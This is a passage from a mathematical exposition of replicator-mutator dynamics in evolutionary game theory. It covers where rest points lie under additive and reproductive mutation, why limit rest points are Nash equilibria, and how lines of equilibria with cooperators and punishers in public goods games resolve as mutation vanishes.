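x_i = μ/(f̄ + nμ − f_i).

The formula restricts where a rest point can be, but it does not locate one by itself, because the payoffs on the right depend on the frequencies. At a rest point, a strategy that earns the average payoff has frequency 1/n. A strategy that earns more than another is also more common, since a higher f_i makes the denominator smaller. Neither statement holds in general for unequal targets, because the numerator is then Mc_i.

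The denominator must be positive, so at a rest point every strategy must earn less than nμ above the average. Bauer and colleagues prove this bound, which they call M, for several populations. For a single population with uniform mutation, the bound can be slightly tighter. Since x_i is less than 1, the denominator must exceed μ, so the advantage over the average must be less than (n − 1)μ. In the worked case the limit is 0.01, and defectors earn 0.00975 more than the average.

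### When copying errors produce no mutants

Under reproductive mutation, suppose that errors are uniform and occur with total probability q, so that each particular wrong strategy has probability q/(n − 1). If strategy i is absent, its growth is the sum of the mutants from all the others:

dx_i/dt = (q/(n − 1)) Σ_j x_j f_j = (q/(n − 1)) f̄.

A multiple of the average payoff now replaces the constant μ. The flow still points inward where the average payoff is positive, but absent strategies stay absent where it is zero, and their frequencies fall below zero where it is negative.

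Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2011), in *Strictly Dominated Strategies in the Replicator-Mutator Dynamics*, avoid both problems by assuming that no payoff in their two-person games is negative and that every strategy earns a positive payoff against itself. Since some individuals always meet others using the same strategy, the average payoff is positive in every population state.

The public goods game does not satisfy these conditions, because defectors among themselves earn zero and so produce no mutants. In the worked case, the reproductive form is

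dx/dt = x [ −0.4(1 − x) + q(2.8 − 4.8x) ].

The factor x in front makes full defection a rest point for every q. The square bracket changes linearly with x, from 2.8q − 0.4 at full defection to −2q at full cooperation. If q is below 1/7, both values are negative, so the bracket is negative throughout and cooperators decline toward extinction from any starting point. At q = 0.01, their share eventually shrinks at a rate of about 0.37 per unit of time and has no positive lower bound.

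Above q = 1/7, full defection is unstable and a mixed rest point appears. At q = 0.2, for example, it has 28.6% cooperators. For general group sizes and multiplication factors, Balabanova and colleagues find that full defection is stable until q exceeds

(d − r)/((d − 2)r + d),

which equals 2/14 = 1/7 for d = 5 and r = 3.

A few cooperators help produce more cooperators because their contributions give defectors a positive payoff, 2.4x, and therefore offspring. A fraction q of these offspring cooperate, which adds 2.4qx to the growth of cooperators. Near full defection, the remaining 0.4qx comes only from the cooperators' negative birth rate and has no biological meaning. Without it, the threshold would be 1/6.

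With a background birth rate B, cooperators appear at rate qB even when none are present, so full defection is no longer a rest point. Chakraborty and colleagues find the same effect in rock-paper-scissors. Each strategy earns zero against itself, so all three corners are rest points under reproductive mutation. When they add a large enough constant to every payoff, the even mix is the only rest point left.

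### When payoffs are negative

In the incentive model of Balabanova and colleagues, an institution spends an amount δ per person, with a share ω going to rewards for cooperators and the rest to fines for defectors. The number b measures how much each unit spent on fines costs the defectors. In a population of defectors, everyone then earns −bδ(1 − ω). The model combines additive and reproductive mutation, and if dx/dt = G(x) is the growth of cooperators, its value at full defection is

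G(0) = μ − bδq(1 − ω).

The additive term introduces cooperators at rate μ. The reproductive term multiplies the error probability q by the defectors' negative birth rate, so it subtracts cooperators even when there are none. If each defector pays a fine of 0.5, with q = 0.05 and μ = 0.01, then G(0) = 0.01 − 0.025 = −0.015, and a frequency of cooperators that starts at zero immediately becomes negative.

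This explains how the model can have no equilibrium, as one of their theorems allows. The theorem gives a range of zero to four equilibria, but by Brouwer's theorem, a continuous flow that stays in the simplex must have at least one rest point. With two strategies, the continuity of G is enough to show this. G is negative at full cooperation, where both kinds of mutation create defectors. If G(0) is zero or positive, G must therefore equal zero either at full defection or somewhere between full defection and full cooperation. So the model can lack an equilibrium only if G(0) is negative. Without an equilibrium, cooperators decline from every starting point, reach zero in finite time, and continue into negative frequencies.

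Their proof that the simplex is invariant shows only that the frequencies keep summing to one, so it does not rule this out. Frequencies of −0.1 and 1.1 also sum to one. A complete proof must also show that no frequency becomes negative, which in this model requires μ ≥ bδq(1 − ω). If this condition fails, a population with few enough cooperators leaves the simplex, even when there are equilibria.

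The same problem can arise without fines. Suppose that a win in rock-paper-scissors pays 1 and a loss costs 1 + ε, where ε > 0. When rock is absent, the average payoff of paper and scissors is −ε times the product of their frequencies. Under reproductive mutation, the growth of rock is therefore negative everywhere on that edge except at its two corners.

One response is to stop the calculation from crossing the boundary. Chakraborty and colleagues reset a negative frequency to zero and continue from there. They also test other rules, such as adjusting a different strategy to keep the frequencies summing to one, or freezing the whole population when it reaches the boundary. In an example where paper can mutate into rock and no other mutation is possible, the rules lead to different outcomes. Under one of them, the population ends up as all paper, even though paper is the strategy that mutates.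 These results depend on an arbitrary choice in the simulation. Adding a background birth rate that makes every payoff positive avoids that choice, but the result then depends on the size of the background rate.

### When mutation goes only one way

Additive mutation can also leave strategies absent if some strategies cannot mutate into others. Let m_ji be the rate at which strategy j mutates into strategy i. An absent strategy i then grows at rate Σ_j m_ji x_j, which is zero if none of the strategies present can mutate into it.

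*Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (Toupo and Strogatz, 2015) studies cases in which only one kind of mutation is possible. If rock mutates into paper, a population of only rock no longer stays that way, but populations of only paper or only scissors still do. If paper instead mutates into rock often enough, rock and paper can settle into a stable mix while scissors goes extinct.

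The version in which a win pays 1 and a loss costs 1 shows how this happens. Without scissors, and with frequencies x of rock and y of paper, the average payoff is zero and paper earns x. Paper therefore grows at rate y(x − μ), where μ is the rate at which it turns into rock. It comes to rest when the share of rock is μ and the share of paper is 1 − μ. Scissors would earn y − x = 1 − 2μ there, because scissors beats paper and loses to rock. If μ is greater than 1/2, a small group playing scissors earns less than the average and dies out, and mutation does nothing to replace it. (Toupo and Strogatz print a general threshold, (ε − √ε + 1)/(√ε + 1), which gives 1/2 only if ε stands for the whole cost of a loss. Elsewhere in the paper ε is the excess of that cost over 1.)

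One-way mutation has similar effects in the reproductive form. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) considers players who always defect, players who always cooperate, and tit-for-tat players, who copy their opponent's previous move and lose a little payoff because their strategy is more complicated. If the only mutation turns tit-for-tat players into unconditional cooperators, a population of defectors remains a stable rest point. Defectors reproduce, since mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 1, but all their offspring defect. If the only mutation turns defectors into unconditional cooperators, pure defection is no longer a rest point. The population can still settle nearby, at a mix of defectors and a few unconditional cooperators, which is also on the boundary because tit-for-tat is absent.

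Under additive mutation, all rest points are in the interior if a chain of mutations leads from every strategy to every other, even when some strategies cannot mutate directly into each other. Suppose that a rest point had some strategies present and others absent. No present strategy could mutate into an absent one, because the absent strategy would then be growing. No chain of mutations could therefore lead from the present strategies to the absent ones, which contradicts the condition. The condition holds in models with several traits in which only one trait can change at a time, since a series of single changes leads to any strategy.

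### Checking the corners

One can find many of these failures quickly by substituting each corner into the equation and calculating the growth of the absent strategies. At the corner where everyone uses strategy j, strategy i grows at rate m_ji under additive mutation and f_j q_ji under reproductive mutation. If all these rates are zero, the corner is a rest point, and if any is negative, the flow leaves the simplex. This test does not detect rest points elsewhere on the boundary, such as the mix of rock and paper, so one must also check the edges and larger faces.

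The test also reveals an error in Toupo and Strogatz. For the case in which every strategy mutates into both of the others at rate μ, they list the even mix and the three corners as fixed points. But in their equation, a population of only rock loses rock at rate 2μ and gains paper and scissors at rate μ each, so the corners are fixed points only when μ = 0. Chakraborty and colleagues, who summarise the same case, correctly give the even mix as the only fixed point. The error does not affect Toupo and Strogatz's main results for this case, which concern the stability of the even mix.

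## Calculating where equilibria move and which survive as mutation vanishes

Under additive uniform mutation, every rest point satisfies x_i = μ/(f̄ + nμ − f_i), but the payoffs on the right depend on the unknown frequencies. When μ is small, it is easier to start from a rest point of the equation without mutation and calculate how far mutation moves it. The calculation also shows whether the moved point still lies in the simplex, as it must for a population to rest there.

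### The first-order shift

Write R(x) for the right-hand side of the replicator equation. Let x* be a regular rest point, so that R(x*) = 0 and the Jacobian J at x* is invertible for displacements whose entries sum to zero. A rest point of the equation with mutation solves

R(x) + μ(1 − n x) = 0,

where 1 stands for the list whose entries all equal one. Suppose that the solution near x* is x* + μv, apart from terms of order μ². To first order, selection then contributes μJv and mutation contributes μ(1 − n x*). The two must cancel, so Jv = −(1 − n x*), and the rest point moves by

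μv = −μ J⁻¹(1 − n x*).

The vector 1 − n x* gives the direction in which mutation pulls the population at the original rest point x*. Its entries sum to zero, so we can apply J⁻¹ to it. If x* is the uniform mix, the vector is zero and the rest point does not move.

With two strategies, let g(x) be the payoff advantage of strategy 1 when its frequency is x. The equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x) + μ(1 − 2x). At an interior rest point g(x*) = 0, so J is the single number x*(1 − x*)g′(x*), and the shift is

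−μ(1 − 2x*) / [x*(1 − x*) g′(x*)].

If the rest point is stable without mutation, g′(x*) is negative and the shift has the same sign as 1 − 2x*, so the rest point moves toward the even mix. It moves further when g′(x*) is close to zero, because selection then returns the population only weakly.

Suppose g(x) = f_C − f_D = 0.3 − x, so cooperators do better than defectors only while they make up less than 30% of the population. (The Hawk-Dove game with G = 0.6 and C = 2 gives the same equation, with x as the fraction of hawks.) Here J = 0.3 × 0.7 × (−1) = −0.21, and the mutation term before multiplying by μ is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. For μ = 0.01, the estimated shift is 0.01 × 0.4/0.21 = 0.019, which moves the rest point from 0.3 to 0.319. Solving the cubic exactly gives 0.317.

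Dividing all payoffs by ten leaves the rest point without mutation at 0.3, but J is then only −0.021, so the formula predicts a rest point at 0.490. The exact value is 0.391. The formula assumes a small shift, and a predicted shift of 0.19 is a sign that it no longer applies.

An unstable rest point moves the other way. If the payoff gap is reversed to g(x) = x − 0.3, cooperating has the higher payoff only when more than 30% cooperate. Then J = +0.21, and the formula moves the rest point from 0.3 down to 0.281 (the exact value is 0.278), away from the even mix. At the old rest point, selection is neutral and mutation adds cooperators, so their share now grows. To cancel this growth, selection must remove cooperators, which it does only below 0.3. Mutation therefore lowers the threshold that separates populations that end up mostly cooperating from those that end up mostly defecting. A population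 that starts with 29% cooperators would lose nearly all of them without mutation, but with μ = 0.01 it ends up with almost 99%.

With three or more strategies, the rest point need not move toward the uniform mix even if mutation pulls it there. Consider a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the loser pays the winner 1, except that paper pays scissors 2. The average payoff is always zero, and the payoffs are

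- f_R = x_S − x_P for rock,
- f_P = x_R − 2x_S for paper,
- f_S = 2x_P − x_R for scissors.

All three payoffs are zero when half the population plays rock and a quarter plays each of the others. The mutation term at that point is (−0.5, 0.25, 0.25), which moves the population away from rock and equally toward paper and scissors. Solving Jv = (0.5, −0.25, −0.25) gives v = (0, −0.5, 0.5). To first order, when μ = 0.01, rock stays at 0.5, paper falls to 0.245 and scissors rises to 0.255.

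Rock, as the most common strategy, loses more players to mutation than it gains. It can hold its share only by earning slightly more than the average, which happens when more players use scissors and fewer use paper. The rest point therefore moves to where payoffs offset mutation, and this shift can be at right angles to the direction in which mutation pushes the population.

### How common an absent strategy becomes

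Suppose that strategy i is absent at x*. To first order, its equation with mutation is x_i(f_i − f̄) + μ = 0, with both payoffs taken at x*. The remaining term, −nμx_i, is of order μ² and drops out. The strategy therefore settles near

x_i ≈ μ/(f̄ − f_i).

Mutation supplies new users of an absent strategy i at rate μ, and selection removes a fraction f̄ − f_i of its existing users per unit of time, so the two balance when its share is about μ/(f̄ − f_i). The general formula gives the same result. A small displacement u changes the rate of change of the strategy's share by (f_i − f̄)u_i to first order, so row i of Jv = −(1 − n x*) is (f_i − f̄)v_i = −1. An absent strategy cannot earn exactly the average payoff at a regular rest point, because row i of J would then be zero and J would not be invertible.

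In the linear public goods game, write a = c(1 − r/d) for the amount by which defectors out-earn cooperators. The equation dx/dt = −a x(1 − x) + μ(1 − 2x) has the two exact rest points

x = [a + 2μ ± √(a² + 4μ²)] / (2a).

Expanding the square root for small μ gives μ/a − (μ/a)² for the lower solution and 1 + μ/a + (μ/a)² for the upper one. The first-order formula therefore overstates the share of cooperators by a proportion of about μ/a. For five players with r = 3 and c = 1, a is 0.4, and the solutions are as follows:

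| μ | Cooperators, first-order formula | Cooperators, exact | Upper solution, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 1.0025 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.0244 | 1.026 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.191 | 1.309 |

If r rises to 4.9, a falls to 0.02. At μ = 0.01 the formula then predicts that half the population cooperates, while the exact share is 29%.

A strategy that is nearly absent can also affect how the common strategies move. In the earlier game with f_C − f_D = 0.3 − x, an added third strategy that earns 0.5 less than the average has a frequency z of about μ/0.5 = 2μ. In this example, its users harm cooperators more than defectors, so the gap becomes 0.3 − x − 2z. At a rest point the payoffs must offset mutation, which requires f_C − f_D = μ(1/x_D − 1/x_C), or about −1.9μ here. Solving 0.3 − x − 4μ = −1.9μ gives x = 0.3 − 2.1μ. Mutation raised the share of cooperators in the game without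 the third strategy, but here it lowers that share to about 0.28 at μ = 0.01. Only 2% of the population then uses the third strategy, but its effect is of the same order as the direct effect of mutation. Both effects vanish with μ at a regular rest point, but they need not on a line of rest points, where a rare strategy can determine where the population ends up.

### Rest points that leave the simplex

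The formula μ/(f̄ − f_i) gives an absent strategy a positive frequency if it would earn less than the average and a negative frequency if it would earn more. When the frequency is negative, the equation still has a solution near the old rest point, but it lies outside the simplex and describes no possible population. This happens to every regular rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium, because at least one absent strategy would earn more than the average there.

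Full cooperation in the public goods game is the simplest example. Defectors would earn 0.4 more than the average, so the formula gives them a frequency of 0.01/(−0.4) = −0.025. The cooperators' share is then 1.025, close to the exact value of 1.026 in the table.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Delayed Replicator-Mutator Equation* (Mittal, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty, 2020) derives exact rest points for four two-player games. In the paper's Stag Hunt, cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting if most others cooperate. In its Snowdrift game, cooperating gives a higher payoff if most others defect. Cooperating never gives a higher payoff in its Prisoner's Dilemma and always does in its Harmony game. The table gives the share of cooperators, x, at the rest points for μ = 0.01 without copying errors.

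| Game | f_C − f_D | Nash equilibria | Rest points in the simplex | Solutions outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 2x − 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.010, 0.5, 0.990 | none |
| Snowdrift | 1 − 2x | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.010, 1.010 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | 0 | 0.010 | 1.010 |
| Harmony | 1 | 1 | 0.990 | −0.010 |

Full defection and full cooperation are rest points in all four games when there is no mutation. Under small mutation, there is a rest point near a corner only in games where that corner is a Nash equilibrium.

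Rest points that are not Nash equilibria disappear even if they are not regular. Suppose that strategy i would earn more than the average at x*. By continuity, it still earns at least some margin ε > 0 above the average everywhere close to x*. In that neighbourhood

dx_i/dt ≥ x_i(ε − nμ) + μ,

which is positive once nμ is below ε. Strategy i is then growing throughout the neighbourhood, so no rest point can lie there. *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* (2015), which studies how senders and receivers come to agree on what signals mean, states the same result for two populations.

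Two statements in the literature omit this condition. Balabanova and colleagues describe full cooperation as an unstable equilibrium of the public goods game when there are no copying errors. This is true only if there is also no additive mutation, because their equation gives cooperators a growth of −μ at full cooperation. Izquierdo and Izquierdo write that the equation with mutation has a rest point near every hyperbolic rest point of the replicator equation (one where no eigenvalue of J has a zero real part). Full cooperation is hyperbolic, with eigenvalue +0.4, but its nearby solution is at 1.026, outside the simplex. Their statement is correct for solutions in general, but for the nearby solution to lie in the simplex, the original rest point must also be a Nash equilibrium.

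The argument relies on mutation to introduce players of the absent strategy, but reproductive mutation may not do this. Duong and Han study the same four types of game with copying errors and a payoff of zero for mutual defection, so a population of only defectors produces no mutants. Full defection therefore remains a rest point at every error rate, even in the Snowdrift and Harmony games, where a lone cooperator would earn more than the defectors around it.

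### Why every limit rest point is a Nash equilibrium

These results describe what happens near a given rest point. One can also start from the rest points of the equation with mutation and find the states they approach as μ tends to zero, called limit rest points.

Dividing the rest point equation by x_i gives the exact payoff advantage of each strategy, which Sigmund writes as

f_i − f̄ = μ(n − 1/x_i).

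The right side is always less than nμ = M, the bound that Bauer and colleagues prove for any mutation targets. A state at which no strategy beats the average by more than ε is called an ε-equilibrium, so every rest point with mutation is an ε-equilibrium with ε = M.

The bound limits only how much more than the average a strategy can earn. In the worked public goods game with μ = 0.01, the bound is 0.02, but cooperators earn 0.39 less than the average. The bound is also uninformative if the payoff differences are small. With r = 4.9, defectors never earn more than 0.02 above the average, so every population state, including full cooperation, is an ε-equilibrium for ε = 0.02.

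If the mutation rates tend to zero and the corresponding rest points converge to a state z, then z is a Nash equilibrium. At each rest point, f_i − f̄ is less than the corresponding value of M, which also tends to zero. Because payoffs are continuous, f_i(z) − f̄(z) ≤ 0 for every strategy i, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. This proof does not require z to be regular or the payoffs to be linear.

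Sigmund uses the argument to prove that every symmetric two-player game has a symmetric Nash equilibrium, one in which both players use the same mix of strategies. For each positive μ, Brouwer's theorem provides an interior rest point. The simplex is closed and bounded, so some sequence of these rest points converges as μ tends to zero, and its limit is a Nash equilibrium.

### Which Nash equilibria survive

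Bauer and colleagues prove that every regular Nash equilibrium is a limit rest point, whatever the mutation targets, by making the first-order calculation rigorous. Some irregular equilibria are not limit rest points.

The equation R(x) + M(c − x) = 0 holds at x = x* and M = 0, and the derivative of its left side with respect to x at that point is J, which is invertible. By the implicit function theorem, the equation has exactly one solution x(M) near x* for each M close to zero, and x(M) varies smoothly with M. If x* lies in the interior, x(M) does too for small enough M, which completes the proof in this case.

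If x* lies on the boundary, one must also show that the solution moves into the simplex. For an absent strategy i, differentiating the equation with respect to M at M = 0 gives

(f_i − f̄) x_i′(0) + c_i = 0.

Since x* is a Nash equilibrium, f_i − f̄ is not positive. It cannot be zero, because c_i is positive and the equation would then fail. So x_i′(0) = c_i/(f̄ − f_i) is positive, and every absent strategy appears at a positive frequency. With uniform mutation, M c_i = μ, which gives the earlier boundary formula.

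The mutation targets affect where the rest point lies when M is positive, but not the limit it approaches as M goes to zero. In the worked public goods game with M = 0.02, the share of cooperators at the rest point is 2.4% if half of all mutants cooperate, 4.5% if 90% do, and 0.5% if 10% do. All three shares fall to zero as M does.

Boylan (1990), in *Equilibria Resistant to Mutation*, proved similar results for a single population whose members play a two-person game. His mutation term can be any smooth function of the population state that never reduces the total frequency of absent strategies, so mutation may depend on payoffs or go from one strategy to another but not back. An equilibrium passes his test if, for every such function, the dynamics with mutation have rest points that converge to it as mutation vanishes. Only Nash equilibria pass, and every regular Nash equilibrium does.

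Without regularity, a Nash equilibrium may disappear. One example is x = 0 in the earlier game where strategy 1 earns 1 against itself and every other pairing earns 0. With mutation, the equation is

dx/dt = x²(1 − x) + μ(1 − 2x).

The right-hand side is positive for every x up to 1/2, however small μ is, so there is no rest point near zero. The only rest point is close to x = 1. Without mutation, x = 0 is a double root of the right-hand side. With mutation, the two roots become a pair of complex numbers rather than moving out of the simplex.

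Boylan's results also rule out this equilibrium. Strategy 2 is weakly dominated, meaning that some other strategy always earns at least as much and sometimes earns more. Boylan shows that no equilibrium that passes his test contains a weakly dominated strategy. Izquierdo and Izquierdo point out that such strategies can persist in the limit of small mutation. Both can be true because Boylan requires an equilibrium to survive under every mutation function, and one that fails this test may still survive under a particular function.

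A Nash equilibrium that is not regular can also survive. Suppose strategy 1 earns −1 against itself and every other pairing earns 0. Near x = 0 the equation with mutation is approximately dx/dt = −x² + μ, so the rest point is near √μ rather than at a multiple of μ. Reducing the mutation rate a hundredfold therefore reduces the frequency of strategy 1 only about tenfold. For μ = 0.01 the approximation predicts a frequency of 0.1, and the exact value is 0.095. A strategy that does badly only against itself is thus much more common than one that always does badly.

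One can predict this survival without solving the equation. Bauer and colleagues prove that if a game has finitely many Nash equilibria, at least one of them is a limit rest point for every choice of mutation targets. Here strategy 2 would earn more than the average at x = 1, so x = 0 is the only Nash equilibrium and must survive. The previous example had two Nash equilibria, x = 0 and x = 1, so the theorem did not guarantee that both would survive.

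The theorem on regular equilibria does not apply to lines or larger continuous sets of rest points, because regular equilibria are isolated. It therefore leaves many games largely undecided. *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games* examines a game with three states of the world and three signals. Its only isolated Nash equilibria are the six ways of giving each state its own signal. All the others, including those with partial communication, belong to continuous sets.

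### From several populations to one

Bauer and colleagues prove their theorems for several interacting populations, such as hosts and parasites, and assume that the payoffs in each population depend only on the composition of the others. The public goods game in a single population violates this assumption, because everyone's payoff depends on how many of their own population cooperate. Bauer and colleagues note that some of their results hold without the assumption, so one has to check each proof to see whether it uses it.

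The bound on payoff advantages uses only the rest point equation for one strategy, and the proof that limits are Nash equilibria adds only the continuity of payoffs. Both therefore hold for a single population. The survival proof requires payoffs to have continuous derivatives, but they can depend on the population's own composition or another's, because in the equation for an absent strategy, the derivative of its payoff is multiplied by the strategy's frequency, which is zero at x*. Bauer and colleagues state that the theorem about finitely many Nash equilibria holds when payoffs depend on a population's own composition. All four results therefore cover public goods games, in which payoffs are polynomials in the frequencies.

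Without mutation, a rest point in a model with several populations is asymptotically stable if and only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium. In a single population, a rest point can be asymptotically stable without being a strict Nash equilibrium, as the mix of hawks and doves is. A single-population model therefore requires a separate calculation to determine whether a rest point moved by mutation is stable.

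### Zero mutation and vanishing mutation

Some rest points of the equation at μ = 0 are not limit rest points, which are the limits of its rest points as μ tends to zero. In the public goods game, the equation without mutation has two rest points, full defection and full cooperation, but only full defection is a limit rest point. In the Snowdrift game, only one of the three rest points at μ = 0 is a limit rest point. In general, the limit rest points are a subset of the Nash equilibria, which are a subset of the rest points without mutation. If all Nash equilibria are regular, all of them are limit rest points.

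Izquierdo and Izquierdo conclude that if a property of the replicator equation disappears in the limit of small mutation, it holds only when copying is perfect. One example is the persistence of full cooperation in the public goods game.

A rest point at a positive mutation rate need not have a counterpart without mutation. Hofbauer shows that if both players always receive the same payoff and selection alone has a stable interior equilibrium, adding mutation whose rates depend only on the target strategy leaves exactly one rest point. But he warns that if the stable equilibrium is on the boundary, mutation can create another stable rest point on the opposite side of the simplex, even with only two strategies. As mutation weakens, such a point must either approach a Nash equilibrium or disappear.

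Zero and vanishing mutation differ in where a population eventually settles, and the difference can take time to appear. Starting from full cooperation in the worked case, defectors take about 32 units of time to reach half the population if μ is one in a million, compared with 9.3 if μ = 0.01. Defectors grow exponentially while they are rare, so each tenfold reduction in the mutation rate delays the collapse of cooperation by only about 5.8 units. For any fixed period, a low enough mutation rate keeps the population close to full cooperation, but the population eventually moves away from it at any positive rate.

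## Finding the limit when equilibria form a line: cooperators and punishers

The theorem on regular equilibria does not cover lines of rest points. These arise when the strategies present earn the same payoff in every mixture, so selection favours no mixture over another. Effects of order μ, which shift a regular equilibrium only slightly, then determine where on the line the population rests. A standard example is a public goods game in which some contributors also punish defectors.

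### How punishment creates a line of rest points

In peer punishment, individual players penalise others in their group at their own expense. Take the five-player game with r = 3 and c = 1, and add punishers, who contribute like cooperators and also fine every defector in their group. Each fine takes 1 from the defector and costs the punisher γ = 0.3. With frequencies x_C, x_D and x_P, a player meets 4x_D defectors and 4x_P punishers on average, so the payoffs are

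- f_C = 2.4(x_C + x_P) − 0.4 for a cooperator,
- f_P = f_C − 4γ x_D for a punisher,
- f_D = 2.4(x_C + x_P) − 4x_P for a defector.

Cooperators earn more than punishers whenever there are defectors, and never earn less, so punishing is weakly dominated. Cooperators benefit from the fines without giving up any payoff to impose them, which is known as second-order free-riding.

Without defectors there is nobody to punish, and cooperators and punishers both earn 2 in any mixture. The whole edge between them therefore consists of rest points. Let p be the share of punishers on this edge. A lone defector would earn 2.4 − 4p, which falls short of 2 by

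Δ(p) = 4p − 0.4.

A mixture on the edge is therefore a Nash equilibrium if at least 10% of the population punishes (p ≥ 0.1), but none of these equilibria is regular. The only other Nash equilibrium is full defection. It is strict, because a lone cooperator would earn −0.4 and a lone punisher −1.6, so it is a limit rest point.

### Why the displacement formula fails

The first-order formula for the shift, −μJ⁻¹(1 − n x*), requires an invertible Jacobian J. To see what goes wrong on the line, start from a mixture with punisher share p, add a small share y of defectors, and change the share of punishers by a small amount w. To first order, selection gives

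dy/dt = −Δ(p) y,

dw/dt = p[Δ(p) − 4γ(1 − p)] y.

Neither right-hand side contains w. If the population moves along the line, selection neither returns it nor pushes it further, so J has a zero eigenvalue and no inverse.

Mutation adds μ to the first equation and μ(1 − 3p) to the second. The first then gives y = μ/Δ(p), the usual frequency of a strategy that would be absent without mutation. Substituting this into the second and setting it to zero gives

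1 − 2p = 4γ p(1 − p)/Δ(p).

The unknown displacement w has dropped out, leaving a condition on p. At most points on the line the condition fails, and there is no rest point nearby when μ is small. Where it holds, one can write y as μ times a new variable and apply the implicit function theorem to the rescaled equations. Then, for every small enough μ, each simple solution for p has exactly one rest point near it.

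### Where cooperators and punishers come to rest

The same calculation gives the speed at which the population moves along the line once defectors have become rare:

dp/dt = μ [1 − 2p − 4γ p(1 − p)/Δ(p)].

The term 1 − 2p comes from mutation between cooperators and punishers, which pulls the population toward equal shares. The last term is the payoff punishers lose by punishing the few defectors that mutation produces. Both effects are proportional to μ, so their balance does not depend on the mutation rate. Reducing μ makes defectors rarer, which reduces the loss from punishing them, but it also reduces the supply of new punishers by the same factor.

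For γ = 0.3, multiplying the condition by Δ(p) gives (1 − 2p)(4p − 0.4) = 1.2p(1 − p), or

6.8p² − 3.6p + 0.4 = 0,

with solutions p = 0.371 and p = 0.159. The share of punishers falls above 0.371, rises between the two values, and falls below 0.159. The rest point at 0.371 is therefore stable and the one at 0.159 is unstable. If the share starts below 0.159, it drifts down toward 0.1, where defectors no longer earn less than the others. They then spread, and the population ends up near full defection.

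Solving the full equations for μ = 0.01 gives rest points close to these limits:

| Rest point | Cooperators | Defectors | Punishers | Punishers as μ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, mostly contributors | 62.1% | 0.9% | 37.0% | 37.1% |
| Unstable | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% | 15.9% |
| Stable, mostly defectors | 2.6% | 96.8% | 0.6% | 0% |

Although punishing is weakly dominated, punishers make up more than a third of the population in the limit. They always do worse than cooperators, but their disadvantage shrinks as defectors become rarer, and mutation turns more cooperators into punishers than punishers into cooperators.

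The population approaches the stable mixture slowly. Near p = 0.371, defectors die out at a rate of about 1.1, while a deviation in the share of punishers shrinks at a rate of only 1.33μ. With μ = 0.001, the deviation takes about 520 units of time to halve. A simulation that stops once defectors have nearly disappeared could therefore end at almost any mixture on the line.

In the worked case, the punishers' share falls slightly as mutation increases, to 36% at μ = 0.1. *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* (2010), which lets the probabilities of cooperating and punishing evolve, instead predicts that punishers become more common at higher mutation rates because there are more defectors to punish. At μ = 0.1 in the worked case, the state near full defection has disappeared, and the only rest point has 56% cooperators and 8% defectors. *Structured populations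 facilitate cooperation in policed Public Goods Games* (2015) describes a similar change in a model with the same three types, where defectors dominate at low mutation rates and cooperators and punishers form a majority at high ones.

Rare defectors help punishers when players interact only with neighbours, whereas in a well-mixed population they only make punishing costly. In the spatial model of *Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (2010), defectors displace cooperators but lose ground to punishers if fines are large enough. Without defectors, patches of cooperators and punishers compete extremely slowly. Even a tiny mutation rate introduces defectors that speed up this competition and help the punishers win.

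### When punishment costs too much

For a general cost γ, the condition becomes

(20 − 10γ)p² − (12 − 10γ)p + 1 = 0.

If punishing is free (γ = 0), the stable share of punishers is 0.5 and the unstable share is 0.1. As γ rises, the two shares move closer and meet at p = 0.25 when γ = 0.4. For larger γ, no solution lies between 0.1 and 1, so punishers decline at every point on the line until defectors can spread, and full defection is the only limit rest point.

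The Nash equilibria do not change at γ = 0.4, so listing them would not reveal this threshold. Nobody punishes on the line, so the cost of punishing, γ, affects neither the payoffs there nor a lone defector's payoff, and every mixture with at least 10% punishers is still a Nash equilibrium. γ matters only because mutation keeps producing defectors.

The line of equilibria exists only because punishers lose no payoff when nobody defects. *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model* (2024) compares this case with one in which punishers also lose a fixed amount for being prepared to punish. Without the fixed loss, every point on the edge between cooperators and punishers is a rest point, whatever the payoff values. With it, cooperators have higher payoffs than punishers all along the edge, and in an example with strong punishment, every population that starts with all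 three strategies ends in full defection.

Mutation can offset only a very small fixed cost. If punishers pay an extra amount k at all times, this adds −k p(1 − p) to dp/dt. With γ = 0.3, the bracket in the equation for dp/dt, divided by p(1 − p), is at most about 0.77, so the mixed rest points disappear once k exceeds about 0.77μ. For μ = 0.01, this threshold is less than 1% of the cost of a contribution.

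### How unequal mutation changes the answer

On a line, unlike at a regular equilibrium, the mutation targets affect the limit itself. Replace the uniform term by M(c_i − x_i), where c_C, c_D and c_P are the probabilities that a mutant becomes a cooperator, defector or punisher. Defectors now settle at Mc_D/Δ(p), and the condition for a limit rest point becomes

c_P − (1 − c_D)p = 4γ c_D p(1 − p)/Δ(p).

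The following table gives its solutions for γ = 0.3:

| Mutants that cooperate | Mutants that defect | Mutants that punish | Stable share of punishers | Unstable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| 45% | 10% | 45% | 47.8% | 10.8% |
| 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 69.7% | 12.7% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | none | none |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | none | none |

The cooperative outcome in the worked case depends on how mutants are distributed among the strategies. Reducing the share of mutants that punish from a third to a sixth removes the cooperative limit. If equal numbers of mutants cooperate and punish, the limit exists only when at most 40% of mutants defect, which is not far above the 33% that defect under uniform mutation.

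Bauer and colleagues give a simpler example with two populations. Row players choose among three actions and column players between two. The row player wins if both players use their first action, or if the row player uses the second or third action and the column player uses the second. Otherwise the column player wins. At every Nash equilibrium, half the row players use the first action, and the other half divide in any proportion between the second and third, which always earn the same payoff.

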